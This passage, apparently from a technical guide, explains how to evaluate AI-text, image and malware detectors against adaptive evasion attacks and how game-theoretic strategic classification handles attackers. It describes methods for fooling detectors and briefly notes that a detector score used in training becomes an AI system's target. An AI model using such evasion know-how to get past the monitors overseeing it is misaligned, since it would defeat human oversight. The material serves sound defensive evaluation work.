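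Look-alike letters were harder to repair. On RAID, true positive rates recovered to between 86% and 104% of their clean level. On DetectRL, where the attack also swaps words, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%.

A larger table, using the 1,861 relevant look-alikes in Unicode's published list, performed worse. It altered 15% of clean RAID documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false alarms on clean human text for four of the nine detectors. This is partly because it turns some versions of a capital I into a lowercase l. Paraphrasing every document before scoring it, which was meant to erase an attacker's edits, lowered the AUROC on clean text from 0.95 to 0.81 in a small test with Fast-DetectGPT, because the paraphrasing program overwrote the evidence of who had written the text.

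Cleaning can't undo synonym substitution, because the substitutes are ordinary words too. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 74% to 30%. It caused almost no false alarms, so it is purely an evasion attack. AUROC₁ fell to 0.67 and AUROC₂ to 0.80. AUROC₁ is the relevant figure, since honest writers don't normally run their work through a synonym program. A one-sided test can show that evasion works, but not that a detector has become more robust.

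A developer who adds cleaning should treat it as part of the detector and set the threshold on cleaned text. The developer should also test the cleaning against an attack designed to evade it. The table's 47 pairs cover nearly all the letters that RAID's attack uses, but an attacker who knew the table could choose letters outside it.

### Attacking the detector itself

These text experiments used alterations fixed in advance and did not search for a particular detector's weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same criticism of many academic tests of defences for language models, so the practice had not ended by then.

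An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likens a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data. If the developers then change the detector, the old result no longer counts and they need a new attack.

The classic demonstration is Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. One detector had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. When they aimed the attack at both the classifier and the detector, the detector failed completely. They beat all ten methods this way, although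 some methods forced them to make larger changes to the images.

One of the ten methods found an apparent statistical difference between natural and altered images, but it came from the test data, a set of handwritten digits whose border pixels are nearly always black. The attacks changed those pixels slightly, and the method detected the change. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, where the borders aren't blank.

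Detectors of AI-generated images are in much the same position today. In *RAID*, an image benchmark unrelated to the text collection of that name, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors directly, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. The AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.05 or less for the other two. An AUROC of zero means every altered real image scored higher than every altered fake.

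That result combines two attacks, because Eddoubi and colleagues pushed fakes towards "real" and real images towards "fake". The two-sided text test applied the same alteration to both classes. Someone who only wants to evade detection has no reason to alter real images, so a separate error rate for each attack would better show what each kind of attacker can achieve. The changes were also large enough to measure clearly, and the researchers don't claim they are invisible.

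In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) needed much smaller changes. They studied detectors that pass an image through part of a known generator and flag it if the generator can rebuild it almost perfectly. Changing the fakes by three or four brightness levels per pixel made them harder to rebuild, and the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below. They changed only the fakes, since that is enough to prove that evasion works.

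Training on adaptive attacks helps. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a second network to check an image classifier's answers and trained it on attacks aimed at both networks. They set thresholds for about 5% false positives on clean images, then attacked this detector and four standard ones using each detector's own scores. The standard detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the adversarial images, and the new one accepted 51% to 57%. But those attacks all limited the change to any single pixel, as the training attacks had, and a real attacker can use whichever kind of change works. When the attack limited the total change instead, the new detector accepted about 95% on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third.

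### When the attack fails

If an adaptive attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the attack may be badly designed. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with a detector that runs a network many times, switching off random parts of it each time, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Their attacks look for an altered image x′ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|^2+c\,\big(\ell_{\text{classifier}}(x')+\ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\big)$$

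The first term keeps x′ close to the original image x. The two losses are low when x′ fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the constant c sets their weight relative to the first term. Each step of the search moves x′ in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

The first attack combined the classifier and detector into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure of variation in the network's answers could change by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c worked throughout. The second attack tried to fool many fixed copies of the randomised network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. Someone who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. The randomness helped somewhat, since the attack had to change colour images about five times as much,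 but people still couldn't see the changes.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The detector hides the direction the attack should take without removing the inputs that would defeat it. Comparing attacks is a good way to spot this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does about as well as one that ignores the defence, because extra knowledge should nearly always help. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports mostly the expected order. A one-step attack was weakest, and the adaptive attack was strongest on two of three image collections. On the third, it was slightly weaker than a standard attack, so that result is worth rechecking.

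Eddoubi and colleagues also tested random noise of the same maximum size. It lowered the AUROC by 10% to 16% of its original value, while attacks designed on other detectors lowered it by 65% to 87%, so most of the drop came from the search for effective changes. They have released their altered images as a test for new detectors. Failing it is strong evidence of weakness, but a detector that passes could still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

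*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends keeping the best attack for each input, because if two attacks each get a different half of the inputs past a detector, an attacker who tries both gets every input past it. Testers should also check that every altered input stays within the stated limit, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did. Herzog and colleagues count an evasion only if their malware detector had caught the file before the attack. If a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious files and an attacker gets 30 of those past it, the evasion rate is 50%, but the detector now misses 70 files, so a reader needs both figures.

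### Measuring bias from image processing

Compression and resizing aren't attacks, but they can push scores towards one class. Ricker and colleagues designed BIAS-ID to measure this. If C(x) is the probability a detector gives that image x is fake, and T_l is a type of processing at strength l, the score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x)$$

They average the shift over real images and over fakes, add the two averages, ignore the sign, and then average over all the strengths tested:

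$$\text{ATS}_T=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left|\bar\Delta_{T_l}(\text{real})+\bar\Delta_{T_l}(\text{fake})\right|$$

This "aggregated transformation sensitivity" runs from 0 to 2. To check that it works, they trained three small detectors on the same images. The detector trained with only the real images compressed learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was real, and scored 1.06. The one trained with only the fakes compressed learned the opposite and scored 0.88. The third, trained with compression in both classes, scored 0.05.

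They then tested six published detectors with six kinds of processing, including rotation and conversion to greyscale, and none was completely unbiased. On one pair of datasets, compression moved AIDE's scores towards "real", yet its accuracy and AUROC both rose. That would have counted as an improvement in an ordinary robustness test, but AIDE's verdicts still depended partly on how compressed the image was, and a different mix of images could turn the gain into a loss.

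A low sensitivity score doesn't mean a detector works. If compression moves the detector's output from 0.1 to 0.5 for real images and from 0.9 to 0.5 for fakes, the shifts cancel and the sensitivity is zero, but the detector can no longer tell the classes apart. Ricker and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can be unbiased and ineffective, so they also report the shift for each class. The measure doesn't cover bias related to a picture's subject, because a tester can't easily change the subject alone. It also doesn't account for an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

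### Reliability and worst-case scores

Dhakal and colleagues, who developed SimLBR, wanted a measure that rewards steady performance across image generators. They adapted one from finance that divides an investment's extra return by its risk:

$$\text{Reliability}=\frac{\text{mean accuracy}-50}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy across generators}}$$

The 50 is the accuracy of random guessing. On a benchmark of 16 generators, AIDE had a mean accuracy of 92.8% and SimLBR 88.4%, but SimLBR's accuracy varied less and it had a higher reliability score (6.2 against 5.4). That consistency is useful to someone who can't predict which generator will come next.

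Used alone, though, the reliability score can rank a worse detector higher. A detector that was right about 60% of the time on every generator, with a standard deviation of half a point, would score 20. SimLBR's best score was 11.9, with a mean accuracy of 94.5%. The score can also fall when a detector gets much better on one generator, because that increases the variation.

Dhakal and colleagues' worst-case score is the lowest accuracy on any generator tested. SimLBR had the best score on both benchmarks, with 88.0% on one and 75.5% on the other. They rightly call the score an upper bound on the true worst case, since testing another generator cannot raise it and may lower it. A developer can therefore get a better score by testing fewer generators.

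Both scores use accuracy, so they can hide false alarms. SimLBR, for example, has 86% accuracy on the Chameleon set but a 20% false positive rate. A more informative test would fix the threshold and report the lowest true positive rate on any generator alongside the highest false positive rate on any kind of real image. Its results would still describe generators whose makers weren't trying to beat the detector, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

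### Warning signs in test results

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rises under attack | The tester altered only the target class | Alter innocent inputs in the same way |
| The false positive rate is the same in every condition | The tester refitted the threshold each time | Fix the threshold on clean data and rerun the test |
| Accuracy improves after compression | Scores drifted towards one class | Measure the score shift for each class |
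| An adaptive attack does no better than a general one | The search failed | Change the attack's objective and average over any randomness |
| The detector works on only one dataset | It relies on an accident of that dataset, such as blank borders | Repeat the test on data from another source |
| Reliability is high but accuracy is mediocre | The detector makes similar errors on every generator | Report both error rates for each generator |

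## Choosing a rule that expects opponents to adapt

An adaptive attack shows how well a finished detector works against an opponent who has studied it. With game theory, the defender can consider that opponent earlier, while still choosing a rule, by working out how people would respond to each option.

### The attacker's cheapest disguise

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave each side its own utility function. The defender gains utility from correct verdicts, loses it through mistakes, and may lose some by measuring certain features. The attacker gains utility when a malicious input passes and loses some for each feature changed.

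Each change a spammer can make to a message lowers its score in a naive Bayes spam filter by some amount, and also takes some amount from what the spammer gains by getting it through. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the message under the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than passing is worth. If passing is worth 20 and each added word takes away 1, the spammer will add up to about 20 words.

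The defender then replies to this strategy. Some of the spam that now looks like message x′ started out as something else, so the filter needs a new estimate of how often spam looks like x′. If A(x) is what the spammer sends in place of message x, the estimate is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A message that falls just below the old threshold is therefore more suspicious than before, because spammers could have disguised many different spam messages to look like it.

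Dalvi and colleagues tested this approach on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, counting a false positive as ten times as bad as a miss. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after spammers added words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and had no false positives. When spammers swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the attack missed 164.

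These results depend on the spammer behaving exactly as predicted. If a blatant spam message would have been easy to disguise, the formula gives it a spam probability of zero, because the predicted spammer would never have sent it in that form. This helps explain why the false positives disappeared, but it also means that a spammer who changes nothing gets through. A safer filter would assume that some spammers don't adapt.

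When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, and the next filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped the words, so the words looked innocent again and the cycle repeated.

### Publishing the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who publishes a rule and then lets people respond. Its opening example is a school that admits children partly on the number of books in their home. That number predicts success at school until parents start buying books that nobody reads.

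Suppose a website gives each account a reputation score from 0 to 100 and publishes reviews only from accounts at or above a cutoff. Honest accounts start at 50 or more and spam accounts start below 50. Reaching the cutoff is worth 1 to everyone, and raising the score costs c per point, so people will raise their score by at most 1/c points.

If c is 0.1, accounts will move up by as much as 10 points, so with a cutoff of 50, spam accounts that start between 40 and 50 get in. The site can stop them by raising the cutoff by 1/c, to 60. Spam accounts would then have to move up more than 10 points, which isn't worth it to them, while every honest account can still get in, so the site makes no errors.

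With many features, the same method works if the cost of moving from x to y has the "separable" form

$$\text{cost}(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Here c₁ and c₂ can be any functions. How far someone can move depends on a single number, c₁(x), so the defender again only has to choose one cutoff. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat an ordinary support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate.

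### Who pays for the higher cutoff

With the cutoff at 60, honest accounts that start between 50 and 60 have to raise their scores by up to 10 points to be treated as they were before. The spammers have stopped trying to raise theirs.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that honest people must bear to pass the "social burden":

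$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=\text{pass}}\text{cost}(x,x')\;\Big|\;\text{honest}\Big]$$

They prove that, when it costs more to look more deserving, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best ordinary rule also imposes a larger burden. If the honest accounts in the example are spread evenly from 50 to 100, the burden is 0 at a cutoff of 50, 0.025 at 55 and 0.1 at 60. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 55 shuts out half of the spam accounts that would have bought their way in. The next 5 points add three times as much burden and shut out no more spam accounts than the first 5, so a site that cares about its honest users may want to stop at 55.

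The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a point costs some people 0.1 and others 0.2, and the cutoff is 57. People with low costs can move up 10 points, so spammers who start at 47 or above get in. People with high costs can move up only 5, so honest accounts that start between 50 and 52 are shut out. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) found that a single published rule produces both errors whenever one group has higher costs than another. Subsidising the disadvantaged group can backfire, because the defender may respond with a stricter rule that in some cases leaves both groups worse off.

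Milli and colleagues looked for similar effects in about 300,000 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The researchers assumed a cost for each point of score increase, so they could determine the direction of the effect but not its size.

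AI-text detectors impose the same kind of burden on honest people. The ghostwriter changed her style to pass detection tools after they flagged work she had written herself.

### Why a fixed threshold is exploitable

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender each choose without seeing the other's choice. The attacker chooses an attack with some reward and keeps that reward even if the defender detects the attack, but detection also brings a penalty. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and is also penalised for false alarms.

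Suppose a company counts the confidential files each user opens in a day. One user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per file and loses 4 if flagged. The company loses 2 for each false alarm. Normal users open one file 70% of the time, two files 20% and three files 10%.

If the company always flags users who open three files, attackers open two and never get caught. If it flags users who open two or more, attackers open one. Every flag is then a false alarm, so the company would rather flag no one, and attackers go back to opening three.

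This cycle ends only if both sides randomise. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Here the company flags nobody half the time, only three-file users a quarter of the time, and both two-file and three-file users the remaining quarter.

| Files opened | Normal users | Attackers | Chance of being flagged | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
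| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 |

The numbers come from two formulas that Dritsoula and colleagues derive. They apply everywhere except at the ends of the range of attacks, where special cases arise:

$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_{\text{d}}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{fa}}}{c_{\text{d}}}\,P_N(r_i)$$

The defender uses the threshold rᵢ with probability βᵢ, where rᵢ is the i-th smallest reward. If the penalty for detection, c_d, is 4 and each extra file brings the attacker 1 more in reward, the probability of detection has to rise by 0.25 with each extra file. Otherwise attackers would all choose the number of files with the highest expected net reward.

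The share of attackers who choose reward rᵢ, written αᵢ, depends on the share of users who are attackers (p), the cost of a false alarm (c_fa) and the share of normal users who behave the same way (P_N(rᵢ)). In the example, attackers open two or three files exactly twice as often as normal users do. They follow the normal pattern in this part of the range because the company would have a reason to flag every such user if they exceeded that ratio. Out of 100 users, 8 attackers and 16 normal users open two files. Flagging them all would gain the company 8 × 4 = 32 in penalties and cost 16 × 2 = 32 in false alarms, so the company does equally well whether or not it flags them.

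Randomising the threshold lowers the company's loss to 36 per 100 users, compared with 56 for the best fixed threshold once attackers respond to it. The loss is 36 however many files attackers open, so the company could publish the probabilities as long as it kept each day's threshold secret.

The thresholds apply to the attacker's reward because if the defender watches one of several equally rewarding attacks more closely, attackers will switch to another. A removable artefact like feature a in the earlier two-feature example adds nothing to the reward, so in this model it would not affect the chance of being flagged. This conclusion is too strong for most real detectors because it assumes that attackers can choose any combination of features. If removing the artefact takes substantial effort or money, the model has to subtract that from the reward.

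### Where the assumptions fail

Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them, because a blocked spammer gains nothing. It fits a malicious app better, since the app may earn money for weeks before the store removes it. They also assume one type of attacker and a fixed penalty for detection.

All of these models assume that the defender at least roughly knows the attacker's costs. If someone starts selling reputation points on the review site for half the old price, accounts can move up 20 points instead of 10. Spammers who start between 40 and 50 then get past the cutoff of 60 again, and honest accounts still have to pay.

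Strategic classification also assumes that honest people respond as skilfully as attackers. The cutoff of 60 gives perfect accuracy only if every honest account below it raises its score enough to pass. If honest users don't know they need to, the site wrongly blocks a fifth of them. Professional spammers are much more likely to know the rules.

The defender also has to list the possible attacks in advance. A new image generator or a new way to hide malicious code may not be on the list, and the defender can learn little about it from an equilibrium for the old list.

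### Measuring what is costly to change

Defenders can measure some of these costs. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment in which an app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. The researchers paid participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls, and estimated the cost of each change from the responses. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much the length varied.

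They then offered money to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that accounted for the measured costs.

Someone who builds a malware or text detector could similarly pay testers to change one feature at a time while keeping the input useful to an attacker, then give less weight to the features that are easy to change. The builder would need to update these estimates of difficulty regularly, because one programmer can write a tool that makes a change almost effortless for every attacker, whereas participants in Kenya each had to change their own habits.

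### Using more than one rule

A defender can also combine two rules that require different evidence, each expensive to fake. Suppose passing is worth $1 to an attacker, and faking the evidence for either rule costs $0.60. An attacker who faces only one rule will pay $0.60 and pass. If an input has to pass both, faking the evidence costs $1.20, which is more than passing is worth.

The argument for independent layers is that an attacker must do extra work to evade each one, but this holds only if no single change evades both rules. Two neural networks trained on the same data may well share a weakness. The layers' false positives also add up, as they do for combined malware detectors.

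Alternatively, the defender can pick one of the two rules at random for each input. An attacker who fakes one kind of evidence then pays 0.6 for a 50% chance of passing, which isn't worthwhile either. Honest people who can satisfy only one rule pass half the time, whereas the layered version always rejects them. But randomising helps here only if faking costs between 0.5 and 1 per rule, because attackers would fake both kinds of evidence if it cost less and wouldn't fake even one if it cost more.

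*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) found the same pattern on three datasets, covering house prices, consumer credit and card fraud. At the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured randomising, choosing randomly between two decision trees was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than using the best single tree. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard. Using more than two trees added little.

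Random rules work less well if attackers can retry without losing anything. If each copy of a message has a 50% chance of passing, a spammer who sends two copies will get at least one through 75% of the time. Giving each account a permanent random rule prevents this, but then the spammer can use test messages to learn the rule. Either way, each attempt has to use up something the attacker must replace, such as an account.

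### The unfairness of random rules

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that randomising can spare honest people the effort of gaming. Suppose the review site draws a separate random cutoff between 45 and 55 for each account. An extra point then raises the chance of passing by at most 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.1, the same as the point costs, so nobody gains by buying points.

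If accounts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the random cutoff misclassifies 2.5% of them. The fixed cutoff of 60 misclassifies none, but honest users spend effort equal to the total value of passing for 5% of all accounts. Braverman and Garg's measure subtracts honest users' effort from accuracy, so the random cutoff scores 97.5% and the fixed one 95%.

An honest account at 51, though, now fails 40% of the time, while an identical account may pass. Braverman and Garg note that the law sometimes requires identical applicants to get identical outcomes. The defender also has a reason to cheat, because once people stop buying points, the site could secretly switch to a fixed cutoff of 50 and make no errors until users noticed and started gaming again. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness, so outsiders can check that the defender draws rules as promised.

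Random selection is much easier to justify for further checks than for punishment. Airport passengers accept random searches, but a student would rightly object to a misconduct finding that depended on a coin toss.

### Secrecy and accountability

Many defenders keep their rules secret instead, which can hurt honest people who have to guess the rule. In the review-site example, suppose the cutoff is 60 but everyone believes it is 59. Honest users who start between 50 and 59 buy just enough points to reach 59, so the site rejects every honest user who starts below 60.

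*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting increase in the defender's error the "price of opacity". It can be negative, because confusion sometimes hurts attackers more than the defender. But in the paper's experiments with loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people saw only how the rule treated others like themselves, and this led to unfair differences between groups.

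Hiding a detector may not work for long either. Geary and Gouk simulated people who shared the verdicts they received from a hidden decision tree. At first, hiding the tree worked at least as well as a published rule that chose randomly between two trees. On the card-fraud data, hiding the tree worked less well than the random rule by the time people had pooled about 100 verdicts, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. Knowing the random rule in full didn't help people predict which tree they would face. When developers use a detector's score to train an AI system, the detector likewise becomes that system's target.

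Keeping a detection measure secret can still be valuable until the attacker learns of it. In one example by Dritsoula and colleagues, a defender who already counted visits to an important server also began monitoring failed connections. This helped a great deal while the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker knew, most of the benefit disappeared, although the defender was still better off than before.

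How much to disclose depends partly on who has to adapt. Most people who run harmless software never need to know how a malware scanner works, so hiding its exact weights does them little harm. But a university that accuses a student has to give reasons the student can contest, and should rely on evidence that remains convincing after the university explains its method.

### Retraining on what the detector missed

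The usual response to new attacks is to keep the rule secret and retrain it regularly. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that this could work poorly, and that the rule sometimes settled slowly or not at all. The alternating spam filters had the same problem. Keeping old attacks in the training data should help, because words that spammers have temporarily stopped using would still count as suspicious.

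Retraining only on attacks that the detector caught causes a more serious problem. Suppose there are 500 attacks of type A and 500 of type B, and the detector catches 90% of A but only 10% of B. The confirmed attacks are then 450 of type A and 50 of type B. If the developers treat everything else as innocent, 450 of the 500 type B attacks enter the training data with the wrong label, which trains the detector to let type B through.

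Leaving doubtful inputs out of the innocent class avoids the wrong labels, but the detector still trains on nine times as many examples of A as of B. Testing won't reveal the problem if the test attacks also come from confirmed cases. The original detector flagged all of those attacks, so its true positive rate appears to be 100% when it is really 50%. If attackers then switch until 90% of attacks are type B, the detector catches only 18% of attacks, even if retraining hasn't made it any worse.

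To find the missing cases, someone has to check a random sample of the inputs that passed, and the sample must be large when attacks are rare. The earlier detector screened a million inputs and passed about 989,000 of them, including 100 of the 1,000 attacks. Checking 10,000 of the passed inputs at random would uncover one missed attack on average. Even if reviewers found none, the detector could plausibly have missed about 300 attacks, which would put its true positive rate at only 75%.

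Reviewers can find more missed attacks by checking high-scoring inputs more often. Suppose they check one in ten of the 20,000 highest-scoring inputs that passed and about one in 120 of the rest, which is still 10,000 checks in total. If half of the missed attacks are in the high-scoring group, they will find about five on average instead of one. To estimate the total, they count each attack found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as about 120. They can't skip the second group, because an attacker who knows the detector well will try to get the lowest score possible.
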